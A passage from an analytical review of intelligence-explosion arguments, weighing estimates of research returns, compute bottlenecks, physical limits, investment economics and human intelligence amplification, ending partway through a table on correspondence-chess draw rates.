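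Yudkowsky describes three possibilities, which he calls fizzle, combustion and explosion. In a fizzle, the return on thinking rises only with the logarithm of the work. A million units of work yield about 14 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 14 raises the yield by about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In combustion, a view he associates with Robin Hanson, AI gradually joins an economy that already grows exponentially and raises its growth rate. In an explosion, the view Yudkowsky defends, an AI can rewrite its software or get more hardware quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

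His main evidence is human evolution. If each step in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He says it did not take ten times as long. In his reply to Chollet, he adds that human brains kept growing for a few million years. Since brain tissue uses a lot of energy, he infers that adding more of it became more worthwhile over that time, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving.

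This counts against the fizzle, at least for minds up to the human level. But evolution selects for surviving children, and a larger brain could have become more useful because our ancestors competed with each other, or easier to feed because they ate better. Yudkowsky calls his comparison of the evolutionary steps "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution also didn't use the cleverer apes to design the next ones, so the record is some evidence of how hard each step was but no direct evidence about a loop.

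His second argument, which does concern the loop, is that people invented farming, science and computers while their brains stayed roughly the same size and speed. They could use the gains to improve education and tools, but not to speed up their neurons. An AI could speed up its own thinking, so he expects its growth to be much faster than ours. In chip design, this would mean that the engineers thought faster with each generation of hardware.

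Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. In reply, Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers thinking a thousand times as fast with the same access to computers. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold, since experiments would hold the researchers back. Even if that figure is wrong, it would be strange if the effect were zero. He also guessed that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up research at most fivefold. That looks low, because the field later relied heavily on larger training runs.

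Human and machine researchers may also differ in how well they work together. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine badly, because they can exchange thoughts only through slow speech and writing. If he is right, estimates based on human researchers will understate what a large group of AI researchers could do. But teams of AI agents may waste effort too, especially if they are copies of one model and tend to have the same ideas.

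### Estimates for AI software

For AI software, the dispute is over whether *r* is above 1. The usual starting point is *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Their simplest method finds *r* by dividing the growth of output by the growth of research effort. More elaborate statistical methods are meant to estimate λ, the effect of adding researchers, separately from β, which measures how much harder further improvements become to find. This works only if the growth rate of effort varies, because when output and effort both rise steadily, many combinations of λ and β fit the data equally well.

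Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteers test each proposed change in public, has one of the cleanest records. If effort is measured by the number of tests, *r* is about 0.8, so the progress of a chess program that did its own research would slow down. For computer vision, Epoch estimates an *r* of about 1.4, measuring progress by the reduction in computation needed to train a system to a fixed standard. Neither estimate is for the large language models that would do the research.

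Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this kind of evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI handled the whole development cycle, from choosing questions to testing new systems. In a Forethought paper later that year on how quick and big such an explosion would be, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

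That range comes from adjusting the computer vision estimate by judgement. Better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run, which raises *r*. But in the past, the computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, and if that computing power stopped growing, *r* would be lower. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1. The range describes the authors' uncertainty and is not a statistical margin of error.

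Chan and colleagues (2026) used an average λ of 1.40 and an average β of 1.01, which give an *r* of about 1.4. The λ is odd because it implies that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while researchers who duplicate each other's work should produce less than twice the progress. The estimate could be above 1 because it includes gains that came from more computing power, or because the data are too limited to separate λ from β. If the true λ is lower and *r* is still 1.4, the loop still accelerates, but more slowly than in their example.

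The table shows what different values of *r* would mean once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. In every row, the first doubling of efficiency takes one year and λ is 1.

| *r* | Where the value comes from | Time for five doublings (32-fold) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.4 | Low end, Davidson and Houlden | 98 years | 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | Stockfish | 7.3 years | 25 years |
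| 1.2 | Central value, Davidson and Houlden | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.4 | Computer vision; Chan and colleagues | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 3.6 | High end, Davidson and Houlden | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |

The published range thus includes both Chollet's stagnation and something close to Good's explosion. An estimate slightly above 1 is weak evidence that the loop accelerates, because a modest error could mean that the true value is below 1 and the loop slows. The middle rows, with *r* at 0.8 and 1.2, also differ less at first than those values suggest. The first few doublings take between three and five years in both cases, and the two loops diverge clearly only later.

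All these figures come from past research by humans. The value of *r* may change as research proceeds, and AI might waste less effort than human researchers or run into different difficulties.

### Exponentially more computing for steady gains

Chess, which Kurzweil also used, is the standard example of a problem where enormous increases in computing power bring only steady improvement. A program that looks one move further ahead has to consider every reply to every position it has already reached. If each extra move multiplies the number of positions by six, a computer a million times as fast can look fewer than eight moves further ahead.

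A 2018 post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy applies the example of computer chess to Good's argument. Chess ratings for computers rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computers and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines were like chess, so that a machine's progress depended only on the logarithm of its intelligence, intelligence would grow over a time *T* like *T* log *T*. That is hardly faster than a straight line, so there would be no explosion. The author, who has studied computational complexity, found this very plausible but did not claim to know it.

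Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that shows the same pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

What the chess example shows about progress depends on the scale. Ratings follow the Elo system, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. The odds rise to about 3.2 to 1 at 200 points and about 316 to 1 at 1,000. A straight line on this scale is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chess ratings don't establish which scale is right for research, and Chalmers had the same problem with measures of intelligence.

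A new method can also break a trend of diminishing returns that looked fixed. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that we can infer little about the limits of machines from the limits of human experts. But much research is far harder to score than Go, where every game has a clear winner.

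A software loop can work even if intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to computing power, because greater efficiency can supply more AI researchers instead of cleverer ones. Thorstad's point about transistors and intelligence casts doubt on whether more computing power will bring vastly better minds, but much less doubt on whether it will bring more research.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

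Some people hoped that complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, would provide firmer limits. A central problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. With 100 variables, there are more than a million trillion trillion assignments to try.

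In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the hardest cases, at least 2^(*cn*) for *n* variables and some fixed number *c* above 0. A stronger version is a similar conjecture about longer conditions.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted both. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the exponent in the new method grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*. Arguments that a self-improving AI must need exponentially growing amounts of computation can no longer rely on the hypothesis.

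Researchers had proved many other problems hard on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. Those problems may still be hard, as Fortnow points out, but after this result the proofs no longer show it. The new algorithm also doesn't help with other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that even the fastest version tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could store an input that large. Fortnow expects that no version will beat the methods people already use.

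The P versus NP question, which remains open, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most theorists think it can't, but even a proof of that would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Results of this kind concern exact answers in the worst cases, while engineers usually need only a good answer in an ordinary case. For example, no known method can quickly find the best possible layout for every chip, but programs still produce layouts good enough to manufacture.

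### Physical limits

Physics sets firmer limits, especially for hardware. Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Heat is already a limit, and if transistors shrink much further, quantum effects will make them unreliable.

Ordinary computing also requires a minimum amount of energy, because it erases information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A chip that does ten million billion simple calculations a second on a kilowatt uses about 10⁻¹³ joules for each, or some 35 million times that minimum. The real room for improvement is much smaller, because each calculation erases many bits and the chip also has to move data along its wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips made with today's basic technology could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient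 as they were then, which is fewer than eight doublings. A different technology might go further, but engineers would first have to develop it and build factories for it.

Nobody has a comparable calculation for software. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. This shows that human-level thinking is physically possible on very little power, but not that ordinary chips could be as efficient.

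Yudkowsky points out that such limits can be too high to protect us, just as a supernova's heat is finite but still overwhelms a fireproof suit. Even a millionfold gain in software efficiency, the low end of Forethought's speculative range, would amount to 20 doublings, enough to run a billion AI researchers on computers that could previously run a thousand.

But progress could start to slow long before it reached a physical limit. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and stays there for five doublings, then drops below 1 as the best ideas run out. With λ at 1, as in the table, progress would peak at 1.8 times its starting speed. If *r* started at 3.6 and dropped below 1 also after five doublings, progress would peak at about 12 times its starting speed.

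## Computing power, money and markets

The condition *r* > 1 describes a loop that runs on a fixed stock of computers. In practice, AI companies keep buying more computers, which creates a second loop. Better AI earns more money, the money buys chips, and the chips are used to make better AI. This second loop can run even if AI does no research, because a larger training run usually produces a better model with existing methods. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add this loop to the equations for a runaway and consider it self-evident that the loop already operates inside individual AI companies.

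### Three loops at three speeds

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, or increases the number of chips that factories produce.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain feeds back | Rough delay |
|--|--|--|
| Software | Experiments, training, testing | Days for a small change, months for a large new model |
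| Chip designs | Verification, manufacturing, installation in data centres | One to three years |
| Number of chips | New factories, data centres and power supplies | Several years |

For a better chip design, most of the wait comes after the design work, as with OpenAI's Jalapeño, and new factories take longer still.

Increasing chip purchases at a steady percentage rate doesn't by itself cause a runaway, but it can keep progress going where a software loop alone would fade.

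The loops can also add up. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths of the loops sum to more than 1. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.8, so it would fade on its own. If the money that AI earns adds 0.2 by paying for larger training runs and 0.1 by paying for more experiments, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. But the money loops can work only as fast as factories deliver chips, so the acceleration could be slow. Nobody knows the real strengths, and the money loops depend on five quantities that the economists have not yet estimated together, including how much extra income or investment a better AI brings.

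### If researchers multiply and computers do not

The software loop is the only one that could run its course within months, so most of the debate is about whether it needs the other two. An AI researcher can propose an experiment in seconds, but the experiment still has to run on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If every idea needs a test and the number of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

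The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using about 20 percent more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2 and the two inputs are substitutes. If they use only about 5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5 and the inputs are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other.

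The standard formula for research output with *L* researchers and *C* units of computing, when both matter equally at the start, is

(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table gives the speed of research, compared with the start, if the number of researchers grows and computing does not.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | A million times | Highest possible speed |
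|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |

Any elasticity below 1 limits how fast research can go. Near that limit, adding researchers hardly helps, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

The value 0.7 comes from a study of workers and machinery in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to suggest that a software-only explosion would stop before software became ten times as efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion but doubts that figures from the wider economy apply. Those figures imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the present speed. They also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about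 two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than cleverer ones, and clever researchers can get more from the same chips by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping the hopeless ones early.

If more efficient software halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that companies use each gain in efficiency to train something bigger. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that the number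 of such experiments does not strictly limit progress, but companies also hired far more researchers in those years, which may have hidden a partial slowing effect.

Forethought's own estimate of the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, largely because lower values seem to imply an implausibly low limit on the speed of progress. At 0.7, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only five or six times as fast. The estimate is a judgement about research that nobody has seen. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the shortage of computing power, software improvements alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

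### Two measurements with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 data points, each for one company in one year. They looked at how much the ratio of computing to staff rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

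In the basic version, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor is 2.58. Computing became much cheaper and companies used much more of it per employee, as we would expect if one could easily substitute for the other.

The other version counts experiments near the size of a company's largest models instead of measuring raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive over the period because the models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

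If the elasticity is above 1, a software-only explosion is possible, provided the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could produce one without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Neither number is reliable. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

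A deeper problem with the estimate near zero is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter, since a constant factor drops out of the calculation. But a fixed fraction means that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote a year later with Cunningham and other economists, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive.

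Even an elasticity of exactly 1, the case with no ceiling, would make a runaway much harder. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing a weight of about two thirds in AI research. If computing stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers counts as only a third of a doubling of research effort. This cuts the effective returns to about a third of the ordinary *r*, which is below 1 in their calculation. On these assumptions, a software-only runaway would require an ordinary *r* above 3.

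They propose that companies settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If either alone would barely help but both together would double the speed, researchers and computing are complements.

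In a calculation that avoids the elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised total research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI gave researchers almost no help. Over those 16 points, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 works out at 9 percent per point. The economists suspect that fourfold is too high, but also that the gain per point is rising, so the loop may still reach the threshold even though this calculation suggests it had not yet done so.

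### Do small experiments tell enough?

The number of ideas a company can test with a fixed stock of chips depends on how large each experiment has to be. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a central point of disagreement is whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. If they do, the company can test thousands of ideas, using little computing power for each.

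Past progress gives some reason to doubt that better software alone could sustain a runaway. Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better methods reduced the computing needed for pretraining by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Some improvements therefore help little until a company has enough chips to use them. In an extreme version of this limit, ability equals training compute multiplied by software quality, but any quality beyond the level of the compute is wasted. A company with 100 units of compute could then raise its software's quality from 1 to 100 and increase ability a hundredfold. After that, even perfect software would add nothing until the company bought more chips. This would be true even if its researchers needed no experiments.

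*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer test, measures how well AI models choose experiments. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while another model writes all the code. The test has eight research tasks, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and only the best attempt on each task counted.

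The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' score with 2.3 times less computing (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Better thinking can evidently replace some computing. But the models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick, clear feedback, and an experiment on one chip is little guide to choosing experiments that need ten thousand.

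More computing doesn't help a researcher who designs poor experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports on AI agents that carry out whole research projects. When one agent repeated eight projects on much faster chips, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. For such agents, better judgement helps more than better hardware. As their judgement improves, computing becomes the scarcer input and could limit progress.

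Forecasts that leave out experiments can overstate the chance of a runaway. In Tadepalli's model, for example, computing power only runs the AI researchers, so they never have to wait for an experiment. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the speed of AI progress, and 49 percent produced a software-driven explosion. He warns against reading this figure as a probability.

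### Hanson's slow and fast economies

Investors can relieve a shortage of computing power if they supply enough money. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Robin Hanson argued that whether a whole economy grows explosively depends on how much people are willing to invest and what they get in return.

People prefer to consume now rather than later, so they invest only if the return makes up for waiting. Hanson put the typical preference at 3 percent a year. If they also expect to be richer in future, they want a higher return, because an extra pound will matter less to them then. With his other values for 1995, including population growth of 1.4 percent and the assumption that investors receive half of the benefit of their projects, the model reduces to

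A = 1.6 percent / (0.5 − s)

where *s* is the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, and *A* is the total yearly return on it, including benefits to others.

| Share invested | Total return per year | Growth of consumption per person |
|--|--|--|
| 34 percent (1995) | 10 percent | 2 percent |
| 40 percent | 16 percent | 5 percent |
| 45 percent | 32 percent | 13 percent |
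| 49 percent | 160 percent | 77 percent |

In the slow mode, at the top of the table, better technology mainly leads people to invest a larger share, and growth rises gently. In the fast mode, people already invest nearly as much as they can, so better technology goes almost entirely into faster growth. Hanson estimates that the share rose from 25 percent in 1905 to 34 percent in 1995. At that pace it would reach 50 percent around 2155, which is close to his forecast of a century and a half.

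The date means little, since Hanson admits that he chose the investors' half "somewhat arbitrarily", and he inferred the investment shares from the model instead of observing them. More usefully, he argues that to get there sooner, a new technology would have to raise the return on the *worst* project that anyone still invests in, so it would have to improve almost every kind of production. Cheaper electricity generation, for instance, would not be enough, because consumers paid mostly for the electricity's delivery. Very profitable projects don't help much either, because competitors anticipate them and start too early, which uses up the extra profit.

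AI could in principle affect nearly all production, since nearly all of it needs thinking, but it had not yet done so by early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Hanson's other model from 1998, which Sandberg summarises, starts from machines that can replace workers. At first such machines are too expensive, so companies instead buy ordinary computers, which make skilled workers more valuable. As the machines get cheaper, they take over jobs, and wages fall along with machine prices. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as before and doubles within months.

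Suppose a machine costs $1 million and does work worth $50,000 a year after expenses. The machine takes 20 years to earn the price of a second one, about as long as it takes to raise a human worker. If the price falls to $25,000, it takes six months. The growth comes from copying workers, not from machines cleverer than people, and Hanson did not assume that faster growth speeds up research. This growth could make people richer if they kept their share of the capital, but those who lived on wages alone would lose.

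The example assumes that factories can supply as many machines as anyone wants at $25,000 each. If they can't, the price rises and growth slows to the speed at which companies can build factories.

### One project or the whole economy

Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky thought that one project could leave everybody else behind. They debated this at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to rewrite itself and improves within weeks or even hours, needing little from outside. He compared this with human evolution, in which our ancestors took over the planet without trading mental improvements with chimpanzees.

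Hanson pointed to farming and industry instead. Both changed the world enormously, but they spread because people copied them and traded with those who had them. He expected an advanced AI to consist of many parts and pieces of knowledge, so a project that kept its improvements secret would miss most of the improvements made by others and would probably fall behind.

Much of this dispute depends on how fast the loop runs compared with how fast improvements spread. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader's AI is about 19 percent more capable than theirs. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable. But if rivals can copy each improvement after a month, the leader's AI is only twice as capable, even at that pace.

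Since 2008, the leading models have come to need data centres that cost billions. A handful of people in a basement could hardly start the loop now, and in that respect Hanson was closer to the truth. But a few companies have enormous stocks of chips, and one of them could still run ahead in roughly the way Yudkowsky feared if software improvements alone are enough. If each round of improvement needs new chips, the company will depend on thousands of suppliers, who also sell to its rivals.

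### Hamacher's market with no steady path

Moravec's equations contain no suppliers or rivals. According to Sandberg, Kay Hamacher criticised them in 2006 for being too coarse and for ignoring problems of coordination, competition, resource allocation and social factors. Hamacher instead proposed a *cobweb model*, an old description of markets in which producers react late.

Suppose buyers will pay a price of 100 − 2*q* when *q* units are for sale. Producers look at that price and plan the next round's output, and they make one more unit for every *s* by which the price is higher. This gives

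next quantity = (100 − 2q)/s

| Round | Quantity if s = 3 | Quantity if s = 1.5 |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 31.1 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 20.9 | 36.6 |

When *s* is 3, each swing is two thirds as large as the last, and the quantity settles at 20. When *s* is 1.5, producers react more strongly to the price, so each swing is a third larger than the last, even though this market started much closer to its balance of 28.6. By the tenth round the formula gives a negative price, so the model no longer applies.

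Chip factories fit this pattern to some extent. Companies decide to build them when chips are scarce and expensive, but the new chips arrive years later, when demand may have changed.

Hamacher was mainly interested in prediction. When *s* is 1.5, a small error in the starting quantity grows about tenfold in eight rounds. If the supply and demand lines are curved, the market can also become chaotic, never settling or repeating, and any small error soon ruins a forecast. This limit on forecasting, or prediction horizon, became more likely when he changed the model to imitate one product replacing another. His singularity is therefore a horizon in Vinge's sense, but it doesn't require a superhuman machine.

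The criticism is fair, but the replacement, the cobweb model, leaves out even more. Technology never improves in it, so it can't show whether improvement would accelerate. It also assumes that producers never learn from the last swing, while real chip buyers sign contracts years ahead to avoid such surprises. The model is most useful as a warning about dates, since gluts and shortages of chips could speed up Moravec's loop or hold it back by years, even if the loop were real.

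### How long investors can pay

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. Although these rates are similar, the companies spend far more than they earn, and outside investors cover most of the difference. The money loop therefore depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn later. This means that it can grow faster than sales would allow, but also that it can stop while the technology is still improving.

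Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion a year and spends $30 billion, nearly all of it on computing. It wants 3.3 times as much computing each year, and the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, so its spending has to grow 2.3-fold annually. If revenue triples every year, it overtakes spending after five years, by which time investors have put in about $270 billion. If revenue only doubles every year, it never catches up, and the company needs more money from investors each year.

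The same arithmetic applies to the industry as a whole. If all AI companies spent a total of $500 billion a year and this grew 2.3-fold annually, it would reach about $33 trillion after five years, more than a quarter of what the world now produces. Two years later it would exceed the world's entire current output. Well before then, either AI would have to make the world economy much larger, as in Hanson's fast mode, or computing would have to grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the risk that AI research will "run out of GDP".

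Companies also can't always find somewhere to run the chips they can afford. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States, and projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Electricity is another constraint. If each year computing capacity grows 3.3-fold and chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient, demand for power grows about 2.4-fold a year. A company that uses one gigawatt today would need about 73 gigawatts after five years, well above Britain's peak demand.

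## Smarter people, human-machine teams and networks

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence don't need an AI that works by itself. Better tools, implants or genes could make people more intelligent, and a network could solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Any of these could start a runaway if the improved people or networks were better at producing the next improvement. The idea of amplifying intelligence is older than Good's paper.

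### Ashby's amplifier and Engelbart's tools

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) compared waiting for a genius to solve the world's problems with breeding stronger slaves in ancient Rome. The great gain in physical power came from the steam engine, not from stronger people. Ashby wanted a similar device for thinking that would take in a little intelligence and put out a lot.

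He treated intelligence as the ability to select. Producing ideas is easy, because any random process will eventually produce every answer. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given short equation over a hundred thousand times a second, if we read their left and right turns as a code. They also spell out all the wrong equations, so the hard part is picking the right one.

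Ashby divided selection into two stages to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Suppose you decide which of two plumbers to call, a choice of one bit. Your secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. Your small selection has controlled a much larger one. In the same way, a designer can specify what a good answer must achieve and leave a machine to reject candidates until one passes.

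This can take too long. If a problem has a thousand settings with a hundred possible values each, no machine could try all the combinations. But if each setting can be chosen separately, there are only 100,000 values to test, which takes little more than a day at one per second. Ashby thought many real problems could be split up this way, at least partly.

Google's AlphaEvolve is a selection amplifier of this kind, and it helps improve the systems it runs on. Ashby's example was selecting an economy with little unemployment or crime, and he did not suggest using the amplifier to select a better amplifier. That would create a feedback loop, but only with a quick test for which amplifier is better.

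In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who later invented the computer mouse, proposed computer tools that would help people understand and solve complex problems. He wanted researchers to use their improved tools to improve the tools further. Each cycle of this feedback loop takes only as long as writing a program and learning to use it.

Engelbart observed that people receive information through limited senses and affect the world through limited movements. Tools can make better use of both, but the brain stays the same, so by Amdahl's law the time people spend thinking limits how much a human-machine team can gain. Programmers have used programs to write better programs since before Engelbart's report, and this has been very useful without causing a runaway.

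### Vinge's case for starting with people

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because in people "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Amplification could add to a mind that already works, while an AI project would first have to find out what people are and then reproduce all of it in machines.

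This is a good argument for tools outside the head, which don't require anybody to understand the brain. It is weaker for changes to the brain itself, because the brain has no design documents and engineers can't copy one, edit it and test the result overnight. AI also required less than the argument implied. Engineers built language models by training them on what people had written, without first finding out how people think.

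Vinge listed projects that he thought deserved more attention, including chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He wanted designers of software for group work to treat the group as a single "combination organism", with rules that keep members' expertise apart from their egos. His list also included the internet and direct links between brains and computers.

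### Genes and implants

Biological selection is the slowest route. Good imagined specially bred geniuses, and parents can now also choose among embryos using genetic scores. In 2019, the geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, with the scores then available, would add about 2.5 IQ points.

This is a feedback loop, because cleverer geneticists might find better methods. But each cycle takes at least 25 years, since the child has to grow up and learn genetics first. A gain of 2.5 points per generation is a tenth of a point a year. Even a method ten times as effective would add only one point a year, while anything that doubles annually grows about 33-million-fold in 25 years. Laboratories might eventually breed several generations of cells in a dish, which would make each gain larger, but the child would take just as long to grow up.

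Brain implants can improve faster than genes. In 1993 Vinge thought a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help people paralysed by strokes. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding new pathways to an adult brain would be harder still, so he suggested experiments that give animal embryos access to artificial neural structures.

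Implants have since progressed as medical devices. In 2023 a Stanford team turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. In 2024 the first person to receive Neuralink's 1,024-electrode implant controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second. Such speeds are a great gain for someone who can't move, but a healthy person can already communicate faster by speaking or typing.

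A much faster link would help healthy researchers only to the extent that slow communication limits their work. An implant that improved memory or reasoning would be far more valuable, but nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person a better researcher. Each new design also needs years of animal tests and clinical trials, and replacing an old implant can require another operation.

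### What became of the chess teams

Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments, of the kind Vinge had wanted, let people use computers as they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that the mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best machines playing alone. The programs were already superhuman, but the players said they could still tell where their own judgement was better.

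The advantage was less clear in the quality of the moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares about 850 performances by freestyle players with a similar number by computers from the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's moves, but the teams' average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The teams may have found the best move more often but made worse mistakes when they missed it.

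Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary, centaur (human-machine) and computer chess tournaments. The skills that mattered in centaur teams were unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess ability. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person's main job was usually to choose between programs when they disagreed, a choice that a program now makes.

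The longest record comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. The table shows how often games in the world championship final ended in a draw. The first five rows come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and the last comes from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

| Final | Years | Draws |
|--|--|--|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 37 percent |
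| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36 percent |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68 percent |
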